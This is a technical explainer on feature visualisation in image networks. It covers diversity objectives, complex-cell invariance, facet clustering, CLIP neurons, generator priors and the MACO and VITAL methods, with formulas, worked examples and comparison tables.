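An optimiser can triple the output by finding the best phase at 56 cycles, even though the filter is no more tuned to one width than the other. A sharp peak at a frequency that fits the stride, combined with a strong dependence on phase, is therefore a sign of an artefact. If the response rises and falls smoothly over neighbouring frequencies and hardly depends on phase, the channel is tuned to the width of the stripes, as were the groups of units behind the high-low frequency detectors. The contrast should be no higher than in photographs, since a unit may respond to strong gratings that would never occur in use.

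**Photographs can test whether a unit really prefers stripes.** Photographs of blinds, fences and woven fabric contain stripes along with shadows, uneven spacing and other objects. One can measure the stripe spacing in pixels, then resize the photograph by a few per cent and shift the crop. If the unit responds more to these photographs than to similar ones without stripes, and keeps responding after these changes, its preference for stripes is real. If it responds to the optimised grid and to perfectly aligned gratings but not to any striped photograph, the grid is of little use for predicting how the unit responds to ordinary images.

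## How can optimisation be made to show several facets?

Activation maximisation often produces nearly the same image even when runs start from different random noise. To reveal more of a unit's facets, researchers have added a reward for differences between images, started runs from different photographs, switched off parts of the network, and steered runs towards a chosen theme. The resulting variety can come from the unit, the photographs or the reward itself, and it is often hard to tell which from the images alone.

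### A reward for being different

*Feature Visualization* optimises several images together and adds a diversity term that rises as the images become less alike. Images of the same facet can differ in most of their pixels, so the term compares textures instead. It does this with a tool from style transfer, a technique that repaints a photograph in the style of a painting.

For each image, the computer takes the activations of all the channels in a layer. It multiplies the activations of channels $i$ and $j$ at each position $(u, v)$ and adds up the products:

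$$G_{ij} = \sum_{u,v} a_{uvi}\, a_{uvj}$$

The table of these sums for all pairs of channels is the image's Gram matrix. An entry is large when two channels are strongly active in the same places, wherever those places are. The diversity term compares the matrices of every pair of images, $m$ and $n$:

$$C = -\sum_{m}\sum_{n \neq m} \frac{\mathrm{vec}(G^{(m)}) \cdot \mathrm{vec}(G^{(n)})}{\lVert \mathrm{vec}(G^{(m)}) \rVert\, \lVert \mathrm{vec}(G^{(n)}) \rVert}$$

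Here "vec" flattens a matrix into a list. The fraction is the cosine similarity of two lists, which is 1 when they are proportional and 0 when they are orthogonal. The optimiser maximises the images' activations plus a multiple of $C$.

Suppose a layer has only two channels, one for fur and one for curves, and every activation is either 0 or 1. The table compares each of five images with the first.

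| Image | $G_{11}$ | $G_{12}$ | $G_{22}$ | Similarity to the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fur at four positions on the left | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Fur at four positions on the right | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Fur at four positions, curves at four others | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0.71 |
| Fur and curves at the same four positions | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0.50 |
| Curves at four positions | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Moving the fur earns no reward, but adding curves does, and it earns more if the curves lie on top of the fur.

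In the article's GoogLeNet examples, the diversity term produced four different curved forms for unit 97 of layer 4a, where ordinary optimisation gave one image. For unit 9 of layer 5a, it produced several types of ball but did not separate them cleanly. According to the article, one might have wanted footballs in one picture and golf or tennis balls in another.

Unit 143 of layer 4a is the most instructive case because the diverse images changed the explanation of what it detects. The ordinary optimised image contains two eyes and edges that curve only downwards, so from that image alone the unit seems to detect the top of a dog's head. Some of the diverse images have no eyes, and one has edges that curve upwards. All of them show fur, which is broadly consistent with the dataset examples. If the images without eyes activate the unit about as strongly as the ordinary image, eyes aren't necessary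 to activate it.

### Simple cells, complex cells and phase

Cadena and colleagues developed a similar method at about the same time, starting from a problem in neuroscience. The primary visual cortex contains simple cells and complex cells, and both respond to stripes or edges of a certain width and angle. A simple cell behaves much like a Gabor filter followed by a threshold, so it stops responding when the stripes move by half a cycle. A complex cell is phase-invariant, meaning that it keeps responding wherever the stripes fall.

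The standard model of a complex cell squares and adds the outputs of two Gabor filters whose stripes are a quarter-cycle apart. If one filter outputs $A\cos\varphi$ for stripes of phase $\varphi$, the other outputs $A\sin\varphi$, and

$$(A\cos\varphi)^2 + (A\sin\varphi)^2 = A^2$$

The complex cell's output no longer depends on phase. In an older model by Hubel and Wiesel, the cell pools several simple cells that prefer different phases. Those phases are never perfectly spaced, so the output still varies a little with phase. In the version Cadena and colleagues built, it stays above about 80% of its maximum at every phase.

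That small wobble is enough to make ordinary optimisation misleading. It creates one best phase, and four of six runs ended there. The result is a single Gabor patch, which a simple cell would also give, so the image doesn't show the property that distinguishes the two cells.

Cadena and colleagues therefore optimised a batch of images $x_1, \dots, x_n$ to maximise

$$L = \sum_{i} a(x_i) + \alpha \sum_{i} \log P(x_i) + \lambda \min_{i,j} d(x_i, x_j)$$

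The first term is the unit's activation. In the second, $P$ is the probability that a separate network, trained on photographs, gives to the image, so this term discourages noise. The third is the distance between the two most similar images in the batch, measured by comparing all their activations in the convolutional layer just before the unit's own.

They used the smallest distance because a high average doesn't guarantee good coverage. For example, if three images of stripes are at one phase and three are at the opposite phase, the average difference in phase between two images is 108 degrees, the same as for six images spaced 60 degrees apart. But the smallest difference is 0 in the first set and 60 degrees in the second. The diversity term in *Feature Visualization* has this weakness because it adds up all the pairs. If four images could range freely between two unrelated textures,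 they would get the best score by forming two pairs, with identical Gram matrices within each pair.

A larger weight $\lambda$ favours variety over activation. Cadena and colleagues tried values from 0.02 to 20.48, doubling each time, and for each unit kept the largest value at which the average activation stayed above 90% of the maximum. For the model complex cell they used a threshold of 80%, and the six images then spread evenly over all phases.

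### What the early layers ignore

In one early layer of VGG-19, this method at least doubled the smallest distance between the images for every unit, and increased it up to 100 times for some, while reducing activation by no more than 10%. All 256 units in the layer allowed more variety than units in a copy of the network with random weights. The networks had the same structure, so training must have produced the difference.

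The units ranged between two extremes. Texture units, such as the one for a dark grid, respond to their pattern at any position. Shape units respond only when a pattern is in a particular place, but its size, colour or exact outline can vary. For example, one shape unit responds to a circular form in the lower half of its receptive field.

Cadena and colleagues measured both tendencies. To measure the first, they optimised an image twice as large as a unit's receptive field so that every crop of it would activate the unit, then compared the crops with the unit's six diverse images. The crops activated texture units about as well as the six images did, but activated shape units much less well.

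For the second, they averaged the six images in pairs, restored the contrast, and measured the activation again. Averaging sounds destructive, but two sets of stripes with the same frequency average to stripes with an intermediate phase:

$$\tfrac12\bigl[\cos\theta + \cos(\theta - \varphi)\bigr] = \cos\tfrac{\varphi}{2}\,\cos\bigl(\theta - \tfrac{\varphi}{2}\bigr)$$

The average is fainter but still the right kind of pattern, so a unit that detects a corner by combining two complex cells, one for each edge, would also respond to the averages. The shape units did respond to them, while the texture units' activations dropped substantially. Units that scored high on one measure tended to score low on the other.

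A shape unit's six images are therefore samples from a continuous range. Counting them as six facets would be as arbitrary as dividing a circle of phases into six parts.

ResNet-50's early layers allowed less variety on average than VGG-19's and contained almost no phase-invariant units, although the two networks classify photographs about equally well. Ordinary activation maximisation would probably have missed this difference. The channel objective would hide it too, because it repeats any unit's pattern across the image.

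The researchers also applied the method to a three-layer network trained to predict the responses of cells in monkeys' visual cortex. It found both simple and complex cells, but no other kind of invariance. They conclude that these cells probably have no other major invariances. This conclusion depends on how well the network imitates the cells, and on whether the distance measure would have rewarded other kinds of invariance.

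### Different distances, different pictures

In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues raise the problem, common to all such methods, of deciding how far apart two images should be and how to measure that distance. They describe the diversity methods up to then as having had limited success.

*Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (Tausani and Muratore, 2025) provides evidence on the choice of measure. Its method starts from a reference image and searches for edits that change the image's representation as much as possible at one stage of the network while keeping a later unit's activation the same. The method doesn't use gradients, so it can also work on a biological brain, where nobody can calculate them.

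When distance was measured in pixels, the images changed mainly in brightness and contrast. When it was measured in the middle or late layers, they changed in texture and pose instead. The unit's response limits which changes are possible in each case, but the researcher's choice of distance measure affects which of them appear. A set of images that differ only in contrast is therefore weak evidence that a unit has one facet.

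### Variety from the network's own pathways

An older approach leaves the objective alone and changes how the gradient reaches the image. Wei, Zhou and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Intra-Class Knowledge Inside CNN*, worked with a network that has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones, in which every unit receives input from all the units before it. Units that replace negative sums with zero pass the gradient back only when they are active. For the score $s_k$ of class $k$, the gradient is

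$$\frac{\partial s_k}{\partial x} = w_k\, M_7 W_7\, M_6 W_6\, M_5\, \frac{\partial h}{\partial x}$$

Here $h$ is the output of the convolutional layers, $w_k$, $W_7$ and $W_6$ are the weights of the fully connected layers, and each $M$ is a mask of ones and zeros that records which units are active. Normally the current image determines the masks, but Wei and colleagues set some of them by hand.

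To find good masks, Wei and colleagues grouped the training images of a class by their activations in layer 7, the second-to-last layer. The groups differed in things such as scale, angle and colour. They then optimised the class score with $M_7$ fixed to one group's pattern of active units. *Feature Visualization* describes this as optimising for the centres of clusters, but Wei and colleagues still maximised the class score and used the group only to determine which units could pass the gradient back.

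They also tried random masks that switched off half the units in layers 6 and 7. Different masks produced objects in different styles, such as another pose or scale, while changing the starting noise had a smaller effect. The random masks were not made from photographs, so this variety must come from the network, which seems to store several templates for one class. But the researchers compared only two masks and two starting points per class, and judged the results by eye.

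Masking $M_5$ limits the image to certain positions. The "terrier" class gave dog heads at every position. The "monastery" class gave domes at the top, windows in the middle and doors at the bottom. These are parts of one scene, not separate facets like fruit shelves and shopfronts.

### Starting from clusters of photographs

Nguyen and colleagues, in their 2016 paper on facets, counted only two facets per unit in the pictures from Wei's team and wanted a systematic way to find more. Their method changes only the starting image. For a class such as "grocery store", with about 1,300 training photographs, the computer

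1. records the 4,096 activations of layer 7 for each photograph;
2. compresses these to 50 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the photographs differ most;
3. arranges the photographs on a plane with t-SNE, a method that puts similar items close together;
4. divides the plane into ten clusters with k-means, which assigns each photograph to the nearest of ten centres;
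5. averages, pixel by pixel, the 15 photographs nearest each centre;
6. starts activation maximisation from each average.

Starting the optimisation from an average of 15 photographs worked better than starting from a single photograph or an average of 50, 100 or 200. The average of 15 is a blurry picture with roughly the right colours in the right places, and the optimisation fills in the detail.

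Besides the produce and the shopfront, the images for the grocery-store unit included a scene with a cashier. The network unexpectedly labelled two of the produce images "custard apple" and "fig", with "grocery store" as its second choice. Nguyen and colleagues take this as a sign that the method has captured real facets, because the photographs in those clusters also look like fruit. They argue that, without regularisers, the optimisation would have made "grocery store" the first choice. The labels could equally show that the starting photographs strongly influenced the result.

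The "ostrich" unit also responds strongly to some photographs of leopards and lizards. When optimisation started from average images of animals other than ostriches, it often turned them into ostriches. The ostrich in the final picture is therefore good evidence about the unit, but the picture no longer shows the leopards and lizards that also activate it.

For hidden units, the method uses the top 1,000 images or patches out of 50,000. Nguyen and colleagues saw no distinct facets in the first two layers, slight differences in rotation and colour from the third, and very different scenes only in later layers. For many units in the sixth and seventh layers, optimisation produced the same picture from every starting image. A penalty for moving too far from the starting image's activations didn't help in early trials.

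The method may partly explain why no facets were found in the first two layers. Averaging photographs weakens stripes whose phases differ, so the starting image contains little of any one phase unless the clustering happens to separate the phases. Using a method that doesn't average photographs, Cadena and colleagues found invariance from the second convolutional layer of VGG-19 onwards. Their result doesn't directly contradict the absence of facets, because the networks differ.

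According to *Feature Visualization*, clusters of photographs separate facets more naturally than a diversity term does, but may be less useful for predicting behaviour on other kinds of data. With clusters, the researcher also chooses the number of pictures, however many facets the unit has. Nguyen and colleagues describe finding the true number of facets as an open problem.

### Themes for CLIP neurons

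The facets of some units differ so much that no single picture could combine them. CLIP, a network from OpenAI, learned to match pictures from the internet with their captions. One of its neurons responds to photographs of spiders, to the written word "spider" and to the comic-book hero Spider-Man. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) studied such neurons with faceted feature visualisation, a method Goh built on Olah's earlier work on diversity.

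The researcher first chooses a theme, such as faces or written text, and collects pictures of it. A simple linear classifier, or probe, then learns to tell these pictures from ordinary photographs using the activations of an earlier layer. Write $g(x)$ for those activations, $w$ for the probe's weights and $f$ for the rest of the calculation up to the neuron. The optimiser maximises

$$f(g(x)) + w^{\top}\bigl(g(x) \odot \nabla f(g(x))\bigr)$$

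The first term is the neuron's activation. The second term estimates how much each earlier activation contributes to it by multiplying that earlier activation by the rate at which it raises the neuron's activation, where $\odot$ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication. The probe's weights then emphasise contributions that belong to the theme.

A simpler second term, $w^{\top}g(x)$, would reward anything typical of the theme. Suppose the probe for text gives letter strokes and white paper a weight of 1 each, and the neuron's activation rises by 2 for each unit of letter strokes but does not change with white paper. The simpler term rewards both equally, while the term in the formula gives a reward of 2 for each unit of strokes and nothing for paper. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* reports far better pictures with the gradient included, and says the likely reason is that the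 gradient filters out features that don't affect the neuron. Using the product of activations and gradient in place of the plain activations in a diversity term also greatly improved the pictures.

OpenAI's summary of the research, *multimodal neurons*, shows neurons under the headings text, face, logo, architecture, indoor and nature, beside an unrestricted version. The architecture, indoor and nature themes came from a collection of scene photographs, and the face theme came from two collections of portraits.

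People choose these categories before looking at the neuron, so the set can't reveal a facet that nobody thought of. A face in the "face" picture also doesn't prove that the neuron responds to faces, because the second term rewards faces too. The neuron's activation on the picture, measured without the second term, is a better guide. If the text version activates the neuron strongly and the nature version barely does, only text is a plausible facet.

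### Are the stray eyes a facet?

The diversity term can lead the optimiser to add the unrelated eyes that *Feature Visualization* warns of. Suppose two images of fur have a similarity of 0.9, and adding eyes to one of them lowers this to 0.6. The pair appears twice in the sum, so $C$ rises by 0.6. If $C$ has a weight of 1, the optimiser will add the eyes even if they reduce the activation by 0.5.

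Cadena and colleagues' 90% threshold limits such losses, but it can't exclude a detail that has no effect on the activation. This hardly matters for their purpose, because they wanted to know which changes leave the response high, and adding such a detail is one of them. The background of their dark-grid images takes many colours because the unit responds almost equally to all of them, and few people would call each colour a facet. It would be a mistake, though, to conclude that eyes raise the activation just because it stays high when they are present.

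One can test an individual image by painting over the eyes with the surrounding fur and measuring the activation again. If the activation doesn't fall, the eyes were not contributing. This tests only whether the eyes matter in that image, and the repainted patch can introduce new edges.

Dataset examples offer a more general check. For unit 143, they supported the interpretation that it responds to fur rather than dog heads. But eyes are a confounder, because most furry animals in photographs have them. A more informative test is to choose photographs that show the proposed facet alone, such as human faces for eyes without fur, and measure how strongly they activate the unit. If they activate it strongly, that supports eyes as a separate facet. If they leave it inactive and fur without eyes activates it, the eyes are probably a product of the diversity term.

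Goh and colleagues tested a CLIP neuron that responds to Donald Trump. They collected about 650 images from across the neuron's range of activation, and a person sorted them into categories without knowing the activations. Among images with activations above 30 standard deviations, more than 90% related to Trump. They then chose images by subject, searching for photographs of various named people speaking at a microphone, and compared the activations. Photographs of Mike Pence, for example, activated the neuron more weakly than those of Trump.

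According to the article, the two checks test different things. Sorting images by activation shows what an image usually contains when the neuron responds strongly. It can miss a category whose images usually fail to activate the neuron, because they are hard to find among the huge number of images with activations near zero. Starting from a category avoids this problem, but depends on how representative the search results are.

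If a proposed facet appears in no photograph, we can't tell whether it is real, because the collection may lack examples of it. When an optimised image started from a cluster of photographs, checking its facet requires new photographs, because resemblance to the ones that supplied the starting image doesn't independently confirm it.

### How many facets does a set cover?

Recent automatic measures don't quite answer this question. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, GPT-5.4 judges whether a single visual feature explains all of a neuron's top images, then describes that feature in a few words. The instructions allow the feature to be something that different objects share, such as stripes or glossy surfaces. This measures whether a set of images is coherent, but a set that omits half of a unit's facets is more likely to pass, so a high score is no evidence that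 the set covers them all.

*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* argues that an explanation should be a whole distribution of images instead of one maximum or a list cut off at a threshold. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of an image among natural images and $s(x)$ the activation it produces. The paper proposes sampling from

$$q(x) = \frac{p(x)\,e^{\beta s(x)}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Of all distributions with the same average activation, this one stays closest to natural images, by a standard measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly to favour high activations.

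The formula shows what a count of facets depends on, though it doesn't give the count itself. As an invented example, suppose that 2% of photographs show facet A and produce an activation of 5, 1% show facet B and produce an activation of 4, and the rest produce an activation of 0. The table gives the resulting mixture.

| $\beta$ | Facet A | Facet B | Other images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 1.0% | 97.0% |
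| 1 | 66.2% | 12.2% | 21.6% |
| 2 | 93.5% | 6.3% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 99.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% |

As $\beta$ grows, the mixture approaches pure maximisation and B's share falls towards zero, even though B's activation is 80% of A's. At $\beta = 2$, more than half of random draws of nine images would include no example of B. Anyone reporting how many facets a set of images covers would therefore also have to report how strong a response must be to count, how common a facet must be, and how many images they drew.

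## What changes when optimisation is tied to real images?

An optimised image can look unlike any input the unit receives in use, while dataset examples can show only what someone has photographed. Several methods fall between the two, optimising an image but using real photographs to limit what it can look like. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) places most visualisation methods on a spectrum according to how strongly they restrict the search.

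### From no limits to a list of photographs

Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, wrote many of these methods as versions of one update rule. At every step, the image changes by

$$\Delta x = \eta_1 \nabla \log p(x) + \eta_2 \nabla \log p(c \mid x) + \text{noise}$$

Here $\nabla$ is the gradient with respect to the pixels, and the multipliers $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ set the size of each move. As before, $p(x)$ is the probability of an image among natural images, also called the image prior, and $p(c \mid x)$ is the probability that the network gives class $c$. The first term moves the image towards photographs in general, and the second moves it towards the class. The last term adds random noise so that the run keeps producing different images.

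Unconstrained optimisation uses only the second term. A penalty on large pixel values amounts to assuming that $p(x)$ is a bell curve centred on the average image, so each step pulls the picture slightly back towards that average. Blurring and total variation are other rough substitutes for $p(x)$. Dataset search is the extreme case, where $p(x)$ is the same for every photograph in the collection and zero for all other images, so one can only rank the photographs rather than optimise an image.

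| Images allowed | Gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Any image | Only the network shapes the picture | Usually unreadable fine patterns |
| Any image, with a penalty on noise | Clearer colours and textures | Loses some real fine detail, and object parts remain scattered |
| Images with the average magnitudes of photographs | Natural balance of coarse and fine detail | Excludes pure stripes and other unnatural spectra |
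| Images whose internal features match chosen photographs | Recognisable objects | Depends on which photographs someone chose |
| Images close to one photograph | Relates the unit to a real case | Covers little beyond that case |
| Images that a generator network can produce | Whole objects and natural colours | Adds the generator's own habits |
| Photographs in a collection | Every picture is real | Missing images and confounders |

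The order is only approximate. For example, a flexible generator can produce images that differ more from photographs than the images from a method that matches features closely.

### Searching through a generator

A generator network turns a list of numbers into an image. In *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016) used a generator trained to reverse part of CaffeNet, a close variant of AlexNet. CaffeNet's sixth layer describes each image with 4,096 numbers, and the generator learned to turn them back into the image. It was trained to produce images that matched the original in their pixels and internal features, and that a second network could not distinguish from photographs.

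To visualise a unit, the computer leaves both networks fixed and changes only the code $h$:

$$h^{*} = \arg\max_{h}\,\bigl(a(G(h)) - \lambda \lVert h \rVert\bigr)$$

$G(h)$ is the image the generator makes from the code. The gradient goes from the unit to the image, then through the generator to the code. The best value of $\lambda$ was 0.005. The researchers also kept each number in the code between zero and three times its standard deviation over real photographs, which improved the pictures substantially.

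Codes from convolutional layers gave repeated fragments, while codes from the sixth layer gave whole objects. Nguyen and colleagues suggest this happens because each number in a convolutional code affects only a small region, so optimisation has to adjust every region without information about the overall layout. A number in the sixth layer can represent a property of the whole image, such as how many robins it contains.

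The pictures looked almost real for CaffeNet and for a network of the same design trained on scenes. They were worse for GoogLeNet and worse still for a 50-layer ResNet, which differs more from CaffeNet. The depth of those networks may also have weakened the gradient, so a poor picture from a ResNet unit doesn't mean the unit learned less than a CaffeNet unit. The method also did badly on human and animal faces, so a facet that involves faces could be hard to recognise for reasons unrelated to the unit.

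### Is the variety in the unit or in the generator?

Generator images can look realistic and still be nearly identical to one another. For CaffeNet's "cardoon" unit, the generator produced close-ups of one plant on a green background, differing slightly in angle or number of flowers. These images closely matched the nine photographs that activated the unit most, but random photographs of cardoons varied much more.

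Nguyen and colleagues tried to close this gap with a learned prior for the code. They trained a denoising autoencoder, a network that removes noise from its input. If $R(h)$ is the cleaned code, then

$$\frac{\partial \log p(h)}{\partial h} \approx \frac{R(h) - h}{\sigma^2}$$

where $\sigma$ is the size of the noise used in training. An unlikely code needs a large correction, and that correction supplies the first term of the update rule.

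The first autoencoder worked only on codes, and its images still lacked quality and diversity. A later version turned each code into an image and the image back into a code, so it could also use what the generator had learned about pictures. This produced better images, and successive samples changed faster. For the cardoon unit, the best version produced a set of images that resembled the random photographs more than the top nine.

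This extra variety can't all come from the unit. An exact sampler would produce images in proportion to $p(x)\,p(c \mid x)$, so the prior affects how often each facet appears. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a unit has two facets:

| Facet A to facet B in the prior | Class probability for A | Class probability for B | Share of A in the samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 75% |
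| 1 to 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 75% |
| 1 to 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 50% |

The unit responds equally to both facets in the top row and strongly prefers A in the middle row, yet the samples in both rows contain the same mixture. Replacing the top row's prior with the bottom row's changes the mixture without changing the unit. If the generator can't produce facet B, the samples contain none of it, however strongly the unit responds to it.

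If a sample from facet B strongly activates the unit, B is one of the things the unit responds to, however rarely the sampler produces it. If the background varies while the activation stays high, the unit tolerates that variation. The proportions of facets among the samples are less reliable, especially because Nguyen and colleagues set the multipliers $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ separately, which worked better in practice but departs from exact sampling.

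A researcher can also create variety by activating two output units together. In Nguyen and colleagues' 2019 survey, maximising the "castle" and "candles" units produced a castle on fire, while maximising "piano" and "candles" produced a candle on a piano. Both pictures strongly activated the candle unit. The castle and piano appear because the researcher chose those units, so the pictures show that the candle unit can activate strongly in these contexts, but not that it activates more strongly in them than in others.

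### Fixing the magnitudes

Fel and colleagues wanted natural-looking images without a generator. They first examined why Fourier optimisation, the approach behind the 2017 recipe, fails on newer networks. They optimised ten images for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes in a vision transformer, averaged the images' Fourier magnitudes, and compared the result with the average for ImageNet photographs. The optimised images contained much more high-frequency energy. The paper shows this excess in two plots but doesn't quantify it. The excess did not appear in older networks such as LeNet and VGG.

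Their method, MACO, gives every image the average magnitudes of photographs and optimises only the phases:

$$\varphi^{*} = \arg\max_{\varphi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Bigl[a\bigl(\tau(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi}))\bigr)\Bigr], \qquad r = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,\lvert \mathcal{F}(x)\rvert$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ converts an image into Fourier components and $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ converts them back. The list $r$ contains the components' average magnitudes across the photographs $D$, $\varphi$ contains the phases, and $\tau$ is a random transformation. Since the phases determine where outlines fall, they are enough to form recognisable objects. Fixing the magnitudes leaves half as many numbers to optimise and removes the need for a penalty on high frequencies.

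In each of 256 steps, the computer adds a little noise and enlarges a random crop that covers about a quarter of the image on average. It also records the gradient at each pixel. The average of these gradients becomes a transparency mask, which hides parts of the finished picture that had little influence on the objective.

The fixed magnitudes limit how much fine detail the whole image can have, although the phases can still concentrate it in one place. They also rule out stripes of a single width. In the eight-pixel example with the filter (1, 0, −1), an extreme case, every choice of phases scored 18.1 once the magnitudes were fixed. MACO would have no gradient to follow, apart from any effect of the random crops, and would return roughly the image it started with.

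Fel and colleagues compared MACO with Fourier optimisation on 500 output units in each of three networks. Their plausibility score is the distance between an optimised image and real photographs of its class, measured in the network's intermediate layers. They also used Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the average and spread of features in two sets of images. Lower values are better for both. FlexiViT is a vision transformer that can use several patch sizes.

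| Network | Plausibility, Fourier | Plausibility, MACO | FID, Fourier | FID, MACO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlexiViT | 1,815 | 1,473 | 250.3 | 230.7 |
| ViT | 1,817 | 1,097 | 257.8 | 241.7 |
| ResNetV2 | 1,837 | 1,248 | 318.2 | 312.7 |

Plausibility improved by 19% to 40%, but FID by only 2% to 8%. The researchers also gave the images to six other classifiers, which recognised the intended class in 48% to 97% of MACO images, depending on the pair of networks, and in 20% to 64% of Fourier images. This suggests that MACO's images contain features that many networks use. The comparison is a weaker test of what one particular unit detects, because other classifiers should do badly on an accurate picture of a quirk specific to one network.

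Natural magnitudes also don't guarantee that the picture contains enough for the network to make the same prediction. In *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025) used MACO to maximise the six features that contributed most to a prediction. A ResNet-50 gave the new image the same label as the original photograph in 92% of cases, but a vision transformer did so in only 11%. Using MACO to maximise six sparse-autoencoder features instead raised the transformer's figure to 99%, so the improvement came from changing what was maximised.

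### Realism against activation

Adding a constraint can never raise the highest possible activation, because it only removes images from the search. Fel and colleagues show how much this can matter in FlexiViT. They removed MACO's extra parts cumulatively, so each of the three rows below the full version also lacks the parts removed in the rows above it.

| Version | Plausibility | FID | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
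| Full MACO | 571.7 | 211.0 | 5.12 |
| Without the transparency mask | 617.9 | 208.1 | 5.05 |
| Also without crops | 680.1 | 299.2 | 8.18 |
| Also without noise | 707.3 | 324.5 | 11.7 |
| Fourier with transformations | 673.3 | 259.0 | 3.22 |
| Fourier without transformations | 735.9 | 312.5 | 12.4 |

Removing the crops and noise more than doubled the logit but worsened both realism scores. Removing the mask had little effect on the logit and slightly improved FID. The plausibility and FID values for full MACO differ from those in the earlier comparison, and the paper doesn't explain why, so they can only be compared within this table.

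Comparing the two versions without transformations is the closest test in the table of the fixed magnitudes alone. MACO's plausibility score is 4% better than Fourier optimisation's, its FID is 4% worse, and its logit is slightly lower. Most of MACO's advantage in realism therefore seems to depend on combining fixed magnitudes with crops and noise.

The trade-off between realism and activation doesn't always hold between methods, because real runs seldom find the highest possible activation. With transformations, MACO beat Fourier optimisation on both realism and the logit, possibly because its two transformations made the search easier than the ten used for Fourier optimisation. The trade-off may not appear at all across units. In their generator experiments, Nguyen and colleagues found no correlation between a unit's activation and how recognisable its picture was.

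### Matching the features of reference photographs

*VITAL*, by Ada Görgün, Bernt Schiele and Jonas Fischer, matches activations instead of maximising them. It changes an image until its activations in several layers have the same distribution as those of 50 reference images. For an output unit, these are random photographs of the class. For a hidden unit, they are the 50 patches of the training images with the highest average activation, with no two from the same photograph.

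For each channel, the method sorts the activations of every reference from lowest to highest, then averages across the references at each rank. It assigns the highest average to the position where the new image is most active, the second highest to the next position, and so on. If $z_i$ is the activation at position $i$ and $z_i^{r}$ is its assigned target, the loss to minimise is

$$L = \sum_{l} \frac{1}{\lvert z^{(l)} \rvert} \sum_i \bigl(z_i^{(l)} - z_i^{r(l)}\bigr)^2 + \alpha_{\mathrm{TV}}\,\mathrm{TV}(x) + \alpha_2 \lVert x \rVert$$

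The first sum runs over the chosen layers, and the other terms penalise total variation and large pixel values. Suppose a channel has activations of 1, 5 and 2 at three positions, and the averaged reference values are 0, 3 and 9. Matching them by rank gives targets of 0, 9 and 3, and the mean squared difference is (1 + 16 + 1)/3 = 6. A pattern repeated across the image would produce too many high activations, so repetition raises the loss unless the photographs also contain it.

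Sorting discards the positions of the activations, which limits how well the method can reproduce an object's layout. The researchers blame the loss of local detail for unrealistic structure in their images of a Persian cat and a husky. Complex scenes, such as those with an ambulance, also came out badly.

For hidden units, the method multiplies each activation by its relevance, an estimate of how much that activation contributed to the target unit. Grass may activate many channels in photographs of birds, but it should have little relevance to a unit that detects beaks. With relevance applied, the picture for the "agaric" output unit showed mainly the mushroom's cap and the colour of its spores. The picture made without relevance was easier to recognise because it also showed the stem people expect.

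For output units, the standard loss uses photographs chosen by label and matches layers below the output, so it doesn't include the unit itself. Swapping the final weights of two classes in the ResNet-50 would leave their pictures unchanged. Because the pictures aren't optimised to raise the class score, the label the network gives a finished picture is a real test.

The table gives this accuracy, the FID measured with ResNet-50 features, and how often CLIP chose the right class name. DeepInversion is an older method that raises the class score and uses feature statistics.

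| Network and method | Accuracy | FID | CLIP's first choice correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, photographs | – | – | 69.1% |
| ResNet-50, Fourier | 21.3% | 422.4 | 6.7% |
| ResNet-50, MACO | 29.4% | 360.7 | 12.9% |
| ResNet-50, DeepInversion | 100.0% | 35.8 | 29.9% |
| ResNet-50, VITAL | 99.9% | 58.8 | 66.6% |
| ViT-L-16, photographs | – | – | 64.8% |
| ViT-L-16, Fourier | 25.3% | 447.6 | 1.7% |
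| ViT-L-16, MACO | 44.3% | 371.5 | 3.9% |
| ViT-L-16, VITAL | 99.8% | 128.0 | 68.2% |

The realism scores rank the methods differently for the ResNet-50. DeepInversion has the better FID, but CLIP recognises VITAL's images more than twice as often. For the transformer, CLIP recognises VITAL's images slightly more often than photographs, probably because the generated images are more typical of their class. FID is also biased towards VITAL, because both compare the features of generated images with those of photographs.

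MACO does much worse in *VITAL* than in its own paper, where other networks recognised most of the images made for a ResNet. *VITAL* used a different ResNet-50 and ran MACO at 224 pixels. It reports that the images were easier to read at 1,024 pixels, but that the network's accuracy fell to 2.1%. Comparisons of MACO therefore depend heavily on the settings.

For 90 hidden units of the ResNet-50, the researchers compared the activation from each method's images with that from the top 50 photographs. A randomly chosen generated image activated the unit more than a randomly chosen top photograph in about 56% of cases for VITAL, 31% for Fourier optimisation and 26% for MACO. Fourier optimisation and MACO maximise activation, so their images were supposed to surpass the photographs. They may have fallen short partly because these methods optimised enlarged crops, while the test probably used the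 whole image.

### The references choose the facets

Averaging references that show different facets can produce an image that resembles none of them. For example, one channel might respond to fruit and another to shopfronts, each with four positions. Fruit photographs have activations of 4, 4, 0 and 0 in the fruit channel and zeros in the shopfront channel. Shopfront photographs have zeros in the fruit channel and 4, 4, 0 and 0 in the shopfront channel. With equal numbers of both, the targets are 2, 2, 0 and 0 in each channel, so the method optimises towards an image that is half fruit and half shopfront. If nine references in ten show fruit, the highest targets are 3.6 for fruit and 0.4 for shopfronts, and the shopfront almost disappears from the image.

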